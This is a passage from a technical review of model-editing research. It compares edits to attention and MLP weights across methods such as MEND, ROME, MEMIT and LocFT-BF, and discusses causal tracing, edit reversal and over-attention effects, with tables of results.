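Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the edit, $c$ runs over the possible answers and $m$ is the permitted change. Another version limits the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. In fact-checking, limiting the change in probabilities preserved 98.1% of other predictions, while limiting the distance preserved 45.1%. Both versions could edit the same weights, so the difference came from the constraint. Also training the editor on paraphrases raised generalization from 82.7% to 95.3% and preserved slightly more of the model's other predictions.

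In the question-answering model, the editor made its largest changes to the query and key matrices of self-attention, which surprised De Cao and colleagues. The size of the changes is only a weak reason to prefer those matrices for editing, since a large change to a matrix can have a small effect on the output.

### MEND and the first direct comparison

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, compared attention with MLPs directly. Their method, MEND, also trains small networks to produce edits, but these networks take the fine-tuning gradient as input. For each token $i$, that gradient is a product of the matrix's input $u_i$ and the gradient $\delta_i$ at its output. MEND replaces both vectors with new ones and adds up the results:

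$$\tilde\nabla_W = \sum_i \tilde\delta_i\, \tilde u_i^\top$$

It then subtracts a multiple of this sum from $W$, so each token contributes a rank-one edit. Training rewards the new answer on a rephrased input and penalizes changes to the model's output on randomly chosen inputs.

Mitchell and colleagues edited the MLP matrices in the last few blocks of four models, then the query, key, value and output matrices in the same blocks. Edit success is the average accuracy on the edited input and its rephrasings. They also measured the rise in perplexity for the two GPT-style models. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well.

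| Model | Edit success, attention | Edit success, MLP | Perplexity rise, attention | Perplexity rise, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| T5-XL (2.8B) | 0.63 | 0.88 | – | – |
| T5-XXL (11B) | 0.78 | 0.89 | – | – |

The MLP edits did better in all four models. In the T5 models, neither kind of edit lowered accuracy on other questions by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Edit success combines the original input with its rephrasings, so the scores don't show whether the attention edits failed on the original input or only on the rephrasings.

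Mitchell and colleagues suggest that editing the MLPs may have worked better simply because they contain most of the weights. In a GPT-style block of width $d$ with an MLP four times as wide, the MLP has $8d^2$ weights and the attention module has $4d^2$.

MEND's design may also have put attention at a disadvantage. MEND trains one editing network for each shape of weight matrix. The two MLP matrices have different shapes, so each gets its own network, while the four attention matrices in a GPT-style block are all square and would have to share a smaller one. Sharing a network between layers did little harm when Mitchell and colleagues tested it, but they tested only MLP edits in two small models.

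### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues ran their comparison to test a theory of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. According to the theory, MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a fact at the subject's name, and attention in later layers then uses it to predict the next word. An edit to late attention should therefore change what the model predicts after a particular prompt without changing the information it stores about the subject.

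"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compares an attention edit with an MLP edit. The attention edit, AttnEdit, fine-tunes the query, key and value matrices at layer 33, where attention had the largest effect in the paper's causal traces, and keeps every weight within 0.001 of its original value. The MLP edit uses ROME, the paper's closed-form method. Both edits made the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when given the original prompt.

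The two edited models answered other prompts differently. Asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention described a symbol of France and mentioned Paris, while the model with the edited MLP called it the symbol of Rome. Asked what the tower stands across from, the attention-edited model answered with the Eiffel Tower itself, and the MLP-edited model answered with St. Peter's Basilica.

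The examples fit the theory, but the two edits also used different algorithms. AttnEdit used gradient descent with a tight limit on each weight, whereas ROME searches for an output that works after many random snippets of text and then solves for the matrix. Meng and colleagues' results on CounterFact show how much the algorithm can matter when the edit always goes into one MLP matrix of GPT-2 XL:

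| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Limited fine-tuning of an MLP also failed on about half of the paraphrases. Much of AttnEdit's failure could therefore have come from the limit on its weights. A fair comparison would use the same limited fine-tuning for both attention and the MLP.

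### Medical facts and adapters that vary with the question

A method for medical models makes the choice of location a matter of degree. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models*, add LoRA adapters to attention or MLP matrices across the layers. They then use causal tracing to set the scaling factor $\alpha^l$ of each layer's adapter for a given question:

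$$\alpha^l = \alpha_0 I^l$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is a constant and $I^l$ is the effect of layer $l$ in the trace for that question, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rank $r^l$ also varies by layer, but it comes from traces over the whole dataset. One example edit changes the side effect of the malaria drug primaquine from "nausea" to "stinging". A rephrased question should produce a similar trace, so the adapters act on it similarly. A question with a different trace gives more weight to the adapters in other layers, where this edit has less influence.

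The method is poorly suited to comparing attention and MLPs in general, because moving the adapters from one module to the other also changes the traces that control them. Any difference in results therefore reflects both the weights and the scaling. An ordinary edit is not scaled this way and acts at the same strength on every question.

Xu and colleagues test specificity more strictly than most. They check whether an edit changes unrelated facts that share its topic, have similar wording or occupy a similar place in a graph of medical knowledge.

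### Training many edits together

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that earlier researchers underrated fine-tuning because they trained on the edits in the wrong order. Those researchers trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never went back. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it makes several passes through all the facts, usually in small batches.

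The order matters because a gradient step on one fact also disturbs facts with overlapping inputs. The next pass of breadth-first training can repair that damage, but nothing repairs it in depth-first training once training has moved on.

Batching also matters, because averaging the gradients of several examples shrinks the changes that only one example would produce and keeps the changes they have in common.

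Yang and colleagues tested the effect of order alone by keeping the batch size at one. They edited 1,000 zsRE facts with FT-M, a method that fine-tunes MLP weights on the full answer. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks covering knowledge questions, sentiment, translation and arithmetic. Each cell gives the depth-first result followed by the breadth-first result.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | General ability | General ability before editing |
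|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3%, 99.7% | 67.2%, 91.8% | 28.3, 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1%, 100.0% | 24.6%, 83.5% | 18.1, 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7%, 99.8% | 34.6%, 77.6% | 25.4, 34.3 | 58.5 |

The gains in efficacy came from facts that depth-first training had overwritten. Yang and colleagues divided the 1,000 facts into five groups and tracked each one. With depth-first training, success on the early groups fell as training moved to later ones, while breadth-first training improved all five together.

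Some of the gain in generalization has the same cause, since an edit that the model has lost can't carry over to a paraphrase. In Llama, the generalization score was about nine-tenths of the efficacy score under either procedure. In Mistral and Qwen, that ratio rose from about three-fifths to about four-fifths, so the edits those models kept also seem to have generalized better.

The new order helped general ability much less, leaving it far below its original level in all three models and even lowering it in Mistral. Larger batches restored most of the lost ability but slightly reduced generalization.

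AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that divides a fixed budget of trainable weights among matrices by importance, improved even more than FT-M. Its efficacy in Llama rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. But efficacy stayed close to zero in either order for two other methods, one that trains on only the last token of the answer and one that allows changes to very few weights.

These results cast doubt on comparisons based on hundreds or thousands of sequential edits. In a conference talk on the same work, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang (2026) summarizes the mistake as "Wrong pipeline, wrong conclusion" and points to the poor fine-tuning baselines in papers on two specialized editors, AlphaEdit and RLEdit. The criticism doesn't apply to AttnEdit or to De Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Each of those edits involved a single fact, so no later fact could overwrite it, and the two orders are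 identical with one training example.

### An edit at every layer

Many fine-tuning methods copied their editing location from ROME and similar work, which had chosen it for a different algorithm. Yang and colleagues therefore tested five locations in every layer: the entire layer, the attention module, the MLP, the MLP's up projection and its down projection. This took 160 runs for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. In each run, they trained the model on 1,000 zsRE facts and measured general ability with a shorter set of three benchmarks.

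| Measure | Best modules | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Nearly all, with the down projection most stable | Nearly all |
| Generalization | Larger ones, such as the entire layer or the full MLP | Early layers, around 3 to 8 |
| General ability | Up or down projection | Later layers |

The model could learn the new answers almost anywhere, including in attention, so the poor results of earlier attention edits don't show that attention weights can't hold new facts. Near-perfect efficacy is easy to reach, though, because even one projection has tens of millions of weights in which to memorize 1,000 answers.

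Generalization varied much more. It peaked in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, recovered somewhat around layers 20 to 25, and then fell again. General ability also peaked in early and later layers, but its later peak was higher. Edits that generalized to more paraphrases thus tended to do more damage elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also tried training several layers at once and training the whole model, but dropped both because the results were poor and general ability suffered.

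Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the modules differ because of how many weights are trained. Training more weights helps the model learn a fact robustly but disturbs more of what it already knows. This fits the comparison of the full MLP with its down projection, which has a third of the weights, but it fits attention less well. In Llama-3-8B, a layer's attention module has about 42 million weights and its down projection about 59 million, yet training single MLP projections preserved general ability better and more consistently than training attention. If only the number of weights mattered, attention should have done the least damage. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the training settings happened to suit attention badly.

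The sweep treats each attention module as a unit, so it doesn't separate the query and key matrices from the value and output matrices. Instead of the usual specificity test, Yang and colleagues tested general ability, which they consider a more rigorous check for damage. The sweep therefore shows how an edit's location affects paraphrases and unrelated tasks, but not similar subjects.

Based on these runs, Yang and colleagues chose one location per model: the down projection of layer 22 in Llama, the whole of layer 23 in Mistral and the down projection of layer 6 in Qwen. They prioritized general ability over generalization, reasoning that extra phrasings in the training data can improve generalization later. They generally advise editing the down projection in later layers, but only their choice for Llama follows this advice exactly. They report that later layers also gave strong results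 in Qwen.

### LocFT-BF against specialized editors

LocFT-BF combines the chosen locations with breadth-first training and batches. Yang and colleagues compared it with six specialized editors, MEMIT among them, on 3,000 facts from each of three datasets. AlphaEdit restricts MEMIT's kind of update to directions that the facts to be preserved don't use, and RLEdit trains an editing network by reinforcement learning. These are some of the results for Llama:

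| Method | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: generalization | zsRE: general ability | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: generalization | CounterFact: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 71.9% | 48.5% | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 65.3% | 33.2% | 55.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1 |

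Across all three models and datasets, LocFT-BF's efficacy was at least 98.8%, and on average it was 33.7 points higher than the next-best method's. It also varied less between models. On zsRE, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 64.5% in Llama but about 3% in Mistral and Qwen. The scoring is stricter than in Meng and colleagues' tests because the model has to write out the answer.

LocFT-BF generalized best in six of the nine combinations. Its worst result was on CounterFact in Qwen, where generalization was 11.8%, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the test prompts, which put irrelevant text before the question, such as a stray name and a list number before a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with random text in front of each prompt, and LocFT-BF doesn't. If this explanation is right, the gap comes from the training data and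 has little to do with where the model is edited. Training LocFT-BF with the same random text would test this.

Yang and colleagues also tested where to edit larger versions of Qwen2.5. Searching every layer of the 72-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so they tried two rules for choosing a layer. One rule kept the layer number that had worked in the 7B model, and the other kept the relative depth, which gave layer 19 of 80 in the largest model.

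| Qwen2.5 model | Layer | Efficacy | Generalization | General ability | Before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6 | 99.2% | 83.4% | 59.3 | 58.5 |
| 32B | Same number | 99.3% | 70.0% | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| 32B | Same relative depth | 99.4% | 68.2% | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| 72B | Same number | 98.6% | 65.3% | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 72B | Same relative depth | 99.3% | 68.3% | 63.9 | 64.8 |

The choice between the two layers hardly affected efficacy. It most clearly affected general ability in the 32B model, where the same-number rule lowered the score by 3.4 points. Generalization was lower in the larger models under both rules. In a separate test with 100,000 zsRE edits, LocFT-BF kept near-perfect efficacy and preserved general ability in the 7B and 8B models, but generalization declined as the edits accumulated.

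### Small models with a known store of facts

Nobody knows exactly where a pretrained model keeps a given fact, so a failed edit may mean a bad method or a bad location. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, avoid this problem by building one-layer transformers around an MLP whose contents they chose. The procedure has three steps:

1. Create an MLP that stores a list of facts, either by training it or by calculating its weights from a formula, and freeze it.
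2. Put the MLP into a transformer and train the other weights to use it.
3. To edit facts, create a second MLP that stores the revised list and swap it in, with no further training.

Each fact links a key vector $k_i$ to an answer vector $v_{f(i)}$. The MLP, written $g$, has stored the fact if its output matches the right answer better than any other answer $v_j$. The smallest gap between the two is the margin:

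$$\gamma = \min_{i,\; j \ne f(i)} \left( g(k_i) \cdot v_{f(i)} - g(k_i) \cdot v_j \right)$$

A positive margin is enough when the MLP receives the exact key, but in a transformer, attention delivers a slightly distorted key because it also picks up other tokens. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, a later paper from the same group, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the transformer could reliably use the stored facts only when the margin was well above zero. Paraphrases cause a similar problem in a full-size model, since each one produces a somewhat different key at the edited matrix.

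The attention weights could have memorized the facts during the second step. To check, Dugan and colleagues swapped in an MLP with an entirely different set of facts and tested whether the transformer's answers changed to match. In their first experiments, which hid a single key among meaningless symbols, they also fixed attention's value and output matrices so that these passed vectors on unchanged, and removed the residual connections, which normally let information bypass the MLP. With these changes, the transformer gave the new MLP's answers more than 99% of the time.

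They then used sentences about books and their authors. After a complete swap, the transformer again gave the new facts with more than 99% accuracy, and its prediction loss on other words rose by about 3%.

Garcia and colleagues edited only part of the list of facts in a similar task and gave each method a combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity. With 10% of the facts changed, swapping in an MLP trained by gradient descent scored 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods. Perplexity on words unrelated to the facts rose by only 2%. When they calculated the MLP's weights from a formula instead, the score stayed above 0.98 when up to 10% of the facts were changed, while the best competing method scored 0.847.

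A swap can change every weight in the MLP and still leave almost all the other facts unchanged, so an edit that changes many weights isn't necessarily broad. This works because the new MLP stores every fact on the list, including those that should stay the same. Nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model, whose MLPs also do much besides storing facts. The specialized editors were designed for this harder case, so their lower scores here are weak evidence of how they would compare in a large model.

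The small models also aren't evidence that large models store facts in MLPs, because the small models' builders put the facts there. They have only one layer, so edits can't be compared at different depths, and no later layers can amplify an edit, cancel it or combine the edited fact with another to answer a question that needs both.

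## Tracing where facts are stored and looking inside edited models

Researchers who built those small transformers, such as Garcia and colleagues, knew where the facts were stored. Someone editing a pretrained model first has to look for where a fact is stored, unless the location turns out not to matter.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. They then used their editing method, ROME, around the layers where restoring clean activations best recovered the correct answer. But causal tracing may not be a good guide to where to edit, because it tracks activations while editing changes weights.

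### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran that test in 2023, fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly, and measured two quantities for each fact at a range of layers. One was the share of the lost probability that comes back when the clean MLP outputs of five neighboring layers are restored. In the notation of causal tracing,

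$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{*,h} - P_*}{P - P_*}$$

The other was how far a ROME edit at that layer moves the probability $p$ of the new answer towards 1:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing did not show where to edit. Facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, were no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts the trace peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but ROME still reached an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6.

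Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in ROME's results the edited layer explains, and how much the tracing effect explains. They repeated the analysis for paraphrases and for neighboring subjects:

| Prediction based on | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% | 27.9% | 1.1% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% | 1.5% |

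Once the edited layer is known, the trace adds almost no information about efficacy, paraphrases or neighbors. The choice of layer matters a great deal for efficacy, somewhat for paraphrases and hardly at all for neighbors. Average specificity was above 0.9 at every layer, so moving a ROME edit to a different layer changes its effect on paraphrases much more than on neighboring subjects.

The 94.7% figure is probably high largely because ROME failed at the last layer. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Fine-tuning a single MLP layer is a better test because its results varied more. In that test, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation in efficacy, and adding the tracing results raised this to 75.8%.

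Perhaps most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, the trace added 0.2 percentage points.

They also measured how well the edited model still predicted its own earlier descriptions of the subject. On this measure the trend mostly reversed, and later layers were generally better places to edit. So the best layer depends partly on which side effect the editor wants to avoid.

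### Changing the task to match the trace

Tracing and editing differ in more than activations and weights. A trace adds noise to the subject and looks for the old answer, whereas ROME uses a clean prompt and inserts a new answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, each closer to tracing in some respect. They ran each with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers:

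| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that the trace added |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Give the right answer although the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has almost the same set-up as a trace, with the same noisy input and the same target. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using the trace to choose a layer. The result for erasure is perhaps more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most with removing it.

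Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition can outweigh the rest wherever it enters. One difficulty they raise with this idea is that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it's odd that an edit works at so many depths.

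Tracing can still be useful. It helped identify the last token of the subject as the place to apply ROME, which works better there on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLPs, in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so their results don't bear on whether to edit attention or MLPs. They show that a trace of one fact is a poor guide to editing that fact, which leaves open whether another kind of analysis could find a good set of layers for many facts at once.

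### Truthfulness edited at random heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) constructs a case in which a successful edit seems to be strong evidence of where a model stores a concept, but isn't. Researchers often rely on such evidence. For example, if changing a component makes a model more truthful, they conclude that the component encodes truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch started from ITI, an existing method that steers Alpaca-7B towards truthful answers. ITI trains a simple classifier, or probe, on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. It then adds a fixed vector to the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with random sets of 16. Editing the heads chosen by probe accuracy worked far better, while editing random heads often had no noticeable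 effect.

This looks like good evidence that truthfulness sits in those 16 heads. But ITI computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. At a head with a poor probe, the vector is likely to be poor as well. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location, so Wang and Veitch trained the edits on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. For a layer with head outputs $o$, the edit adds

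$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h\, b_h$$

to the residual stream. $H$ is the chosen set of heads, $W_h$ is head $h$'s part of the output projection, and training finds $a$ and $b_h$. In effect this is a rank-one edit to the output projection.

Trained edits to the 16 probed heads worked about as well as training the output projections of the whole model, but edits to random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

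The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank given answers. They may affect the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers more than they affect what it writes.

Location still mattered in these tests, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short, but the probes didn't identify the ones that worked. The restriction to a few heads also applies only to $b$, not to $a$, so the strength of the edit, $a \cdot o$, can depend on all 32 heads in the layer even when the edit writes through only one.

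### Editing the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply that it depends on how the editor locates the fact. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so it can favor components that turn a fact into an answer in a particular format. Those components may be useless when the question comes in another format. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject, a step they call fact lookup.

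Their main dataset links each of 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or American football. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for that dataset they first found the components that affect the answer directly, and then the MLPs that affect it mainly through those components.

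Next they fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to name the wrong sport for some athletes, changing either the lookup layers or the components that causal tracing had identified. Both approaches used the same loss and the same number of trainable weights. The loss also rewarded correct answers about other athletes and good predictions of ordinary text.

All the training examples asked the model to complete a sentence. When the test was a multiple-choice question instead, the lookup edits beat every alternative by more than 40% at producing the new sport. The alternatives included training random MLPs, all the MLPs and the whole model. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and caused slightly fewer errors on neighboring subjects.

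Guo and colleagues used a relearning test to check whether edited models still contained the old facts. They retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Since the athletes in the second half never appeared in the retraining, the models must have kept some information about their old sports.

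They also applied their probes to the edited models. After edits guided by tracing, probes in early layers still recovered the old sport almost perfectly, while after lookup edits they increasingly recovered the new one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an edit can't affect activations in the layers before it. An edit to later layers will leave the old answer readable in early ones however well it works.

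The advantage also depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, or did the same for another sport, it made little difference which components they edited, apart from a small gain on multiple-choice questions. They don't explain why, but the model may learn to replace one sport with another, which doesn't require changing what it knows about any individual athlete.

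These results agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, which often did no better than training the whole model. They also suggest that another kind of analysis can help an editor, which Hase and colleagues had left open as a possibility. But Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts, so depth alone could explain part of their success. Yang and colleagues found the best generalization in early layers without analyzing any mechanism. The comparison with random MLPs doesn't rule out this explanation, because those MLPs come from all depths. A stronger control would train equally large blocks of neighboring MLPs at each depth and check whether the lookup layers still do better.

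### One mask for many edits

ROME changes one matrix in the middle of the model, and the vector that triggers the change appears at the subject's last token. If the prompt continues after the subject, the new answer forms at a later position, the end of the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so it has to carry the edit's effect there. It's less clear whether the edit changes only the information attention carries or also which positions it reads from.

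Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, approached this by trying to undo edits. They trained a mask $K$ of zeros and ones over the edited matrix, so that the model uses

$$(W + D) \odot K$$

where $W$ is the old matrix and $D$ the edit. Training favored masks that make the old answer more likely than the new one, remove few weights and keep the model's other predictions close to the original's. A single mask had to work for 3,000 separate ROME edits at once, each with its own $D$. They trained another mask for MEMIT, using one of the layers it had edited.

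The masks also reversed most edits that they hadn't been trained on:

| Model | ROME: weights removed | ROME: edits reversed | MEMIT: weights removed | MEMIT: edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 4.5% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 7.9% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more likely than the new one. In GPT-2 XL, the top prediction also returned to the original in 77% of the unseen ROME edits. The mask reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama when the edits changed kinds of fact absent from the mask's training, such as a different relation between subject and answer.

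The same mask reversed some of the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. One edit pushed perplexity above 21 million, and the mask reduced it to 55. In Llama, where ROME did little damage, the mask raised perplexity slightly.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME computed new edits for GPT-2 XL. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs the masked weights, and that its edits suppress old facts without erasing them.

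The old fact survives, as expected. ROME adds $D$ to $W$ and leaves every other layer untouched, so subtracting $D$ would restore the original model exactly. The experiment shows that one crude intervention undoes edits to thousands of different facts without requiring knowledge of any of them.

It is less clear how the mask reverses edits. It sets the weights it removes to zero rather than restoring their old values, which deletes part of $W$ as well as part of $D$. Only 18% of the removed weights were among those that ROME had changed most, and the edit was weaker at the removed positions than in the matrix as a whole. Some of the reversal may therefore come from disturbing the layer in a way that favors old answers. Removing the 30% of weights with the largest changes reversed over 90% of edits, so edits can also be undone without a learned mask, though this removes more weights.

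The blocking test has a similar weakness. Masking any tenth of a layer's weights might make the layer harder to edit, and a random mask of the same size would measure that effect. The masked weights also can't be strictly necessary, since 38% of edits still succeeded.

### Does the edit attract attention?

To see what happens after the edited layer, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each module's output contributed to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited MLP's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention modules in later layers contributed much more to the new answer than they normally do to the old one, while later MLPs behaved much as before. In Llama, the attention modules' contribution jumped later, around layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these jumps in both models.

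They call this overattention and describe the edit as hijacking attention. But a module's contribution can grow without the module attending to anything new. An attention head takes a weighted sum of values, and position $j$ adds $\alpha_j v_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ the value vector. After an edit, this term changes by

$$\Delta(\alpha_j v_j) = \alpha_j\,\Delta v_j + \Delta\alpha_j\, v_j + \Delta\alpha_j\,\Delta v_j$$

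The first part is new content that the head reads with its old weights, while the other two require a change in where the head reads. A jump in the total could come from the first part alone, in which case attention would be passing the edit along as it ordinarily does.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, separate the two. They began with a failure that ordinary specificity tests miss. In CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, the edited subject never appears. Wang and colleagues added two tests in which it does. One asks about a different property of the edited subject, such as the color of the Eiffel Tower after an edit to its location. The other puts the edited statement in front of a question about a neighbor, such as the Louvre. They scored both by how often the right answer was more likely than the edit's new answer:

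| GPT-J | Paraphrases | Neighbors | Neighbors after the edited statement | Other properties of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 17.7% | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 80.3% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| MEMIT | 95.5% | 81.4% | 38.0% | 25.8% |

After ROME edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, the model tends to prefer "New York" as an answer to almost any question about the tower, even though ROME edits show almost no side effects on the usual test. We would expect something like this preference from the algebra of the down projection, and the term in ROME's loss meant to protect the subject's other properties evidently isn't enough to prevent it.

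Wang and colleagues found that the more an edit changed the attention weights at the end of the prompt, the more likely the wrong answer was. The correlation was 0.62 for questions about the subject's other properties and 0.49 for questions about neighboring subjects that came after the edited statement. Extra attention to the subject's last token predicted the error better than changes in attention to other tokens did.

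They then ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten neighboring layers, keeping the edited model's values. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the wrong answer by 54% on one test and 90% on the other. Because only the weights $\alpha$ changed, this is direct evidence that the edit alters which positions later heads attend to, and that this shift causes much of the damage to other answers.

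### Restraining attention without moving the edit

The extra attention may cause the damage, so Wang and colleagues tried to limit that attention by adding a penalty to ROME's search for the output vector. The penalty applies to heads that attend to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit, and it pulls their attention weights back towards the original values.

In GPT-J, the score for other properties rose from 11.9% to 27.8%, and the score for neighbors after the edited statement rose from 30.4% to 49.4%. Generalization fell from 99.6% to 96.4%, and efficacy barely changed. The edit still changed the same MLP matrix, so the gain in specificity came entirely from writing a different vector into it.

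With the penalty, 99.8% of edits still worked on the original prompt, which casts some doubt on the claim by Holmov and colleagues that overattention makes edits succeed. The penalty limits only the most extreme heads, so some extra attention surely remained. Still, if success depended on it as heavily as they suggest, limiting it should have made more edits fail. The extra attention looks more like a by-product of ROME's search, which favors a very confident answer and, without the penalty, has little to keep it from increasing attention to get one.

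Even with the penalty, the score for other properties stayed far below the unedited model's 79.7%. Some of the remaining damage probably comes from the content of the edited vector, which attention reads even when the attention weights are normal.

### Attribution after the edit

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared four kinds of edit in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one MLP layer, and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. For each module output $c$ they computed how much adding it to the residual stream $h$ changes the log-probability of an answer $y$,

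$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

and then how this contribution differed between the edited and the unedited model. They averaged over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

In the successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers supplied most of the added support for the new answer. MLPs added almost none in GPT-2 XL and a little in Llama-2. Attention and MLPs together reduced support for the old answer.

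The pattern agrees with the measurements by Holmov and colleagues but has the same limitation, because $C$ doesn't separate what a head reads from where it reads. In-context editing changes no weights, yet attention supplies the new answer in a similar way. This suggests that much of the pattern reflects how a model normally brings information to the end of a prompt, and that it would look similar wherever the new fact came from.

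Cao and colleagues went on to test the pattern by steering. They left the weights alone and learned a map that shifts activations from those typical of the old answer to those typical of the new one, using the last token of the prompt. The efficacy on 120 CounterFact facts depended strongly on which activations they shifted:

| Outputs shifted in GPT-2 XL | Layers 0–25 | Layers 15–40 | Layers 22–47 |
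|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 18% | 98% | 89% |
| MLP | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Residual stream after attention | 22% | 99% | 99% |

On the same 120 facts, ROME had an efficacy of 100% after changing a single MLP matrix, so this table does not show that MLPs are the wrong place to edit facts. The two results are compatible because they concern different positions in the prompt. ROME's edit takes effect at the subject, where the MLP writes what attention will later read. The steering map is built from activations at the end of the prompt, where the MLPs apparently have little influence over which answer the model gives.

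This is the clearest case of weights changing in one part of the model while the new answer forms in another. It's also a reason not to choose which weights to train by looking inside a model that has already been edited. Someone who looked for the largest contributions to the new answer would pick late attention. But when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned late attention, their edit didn't carry over to other questions about the Eiffel Tower, although they also used a different algorithm for that edit.

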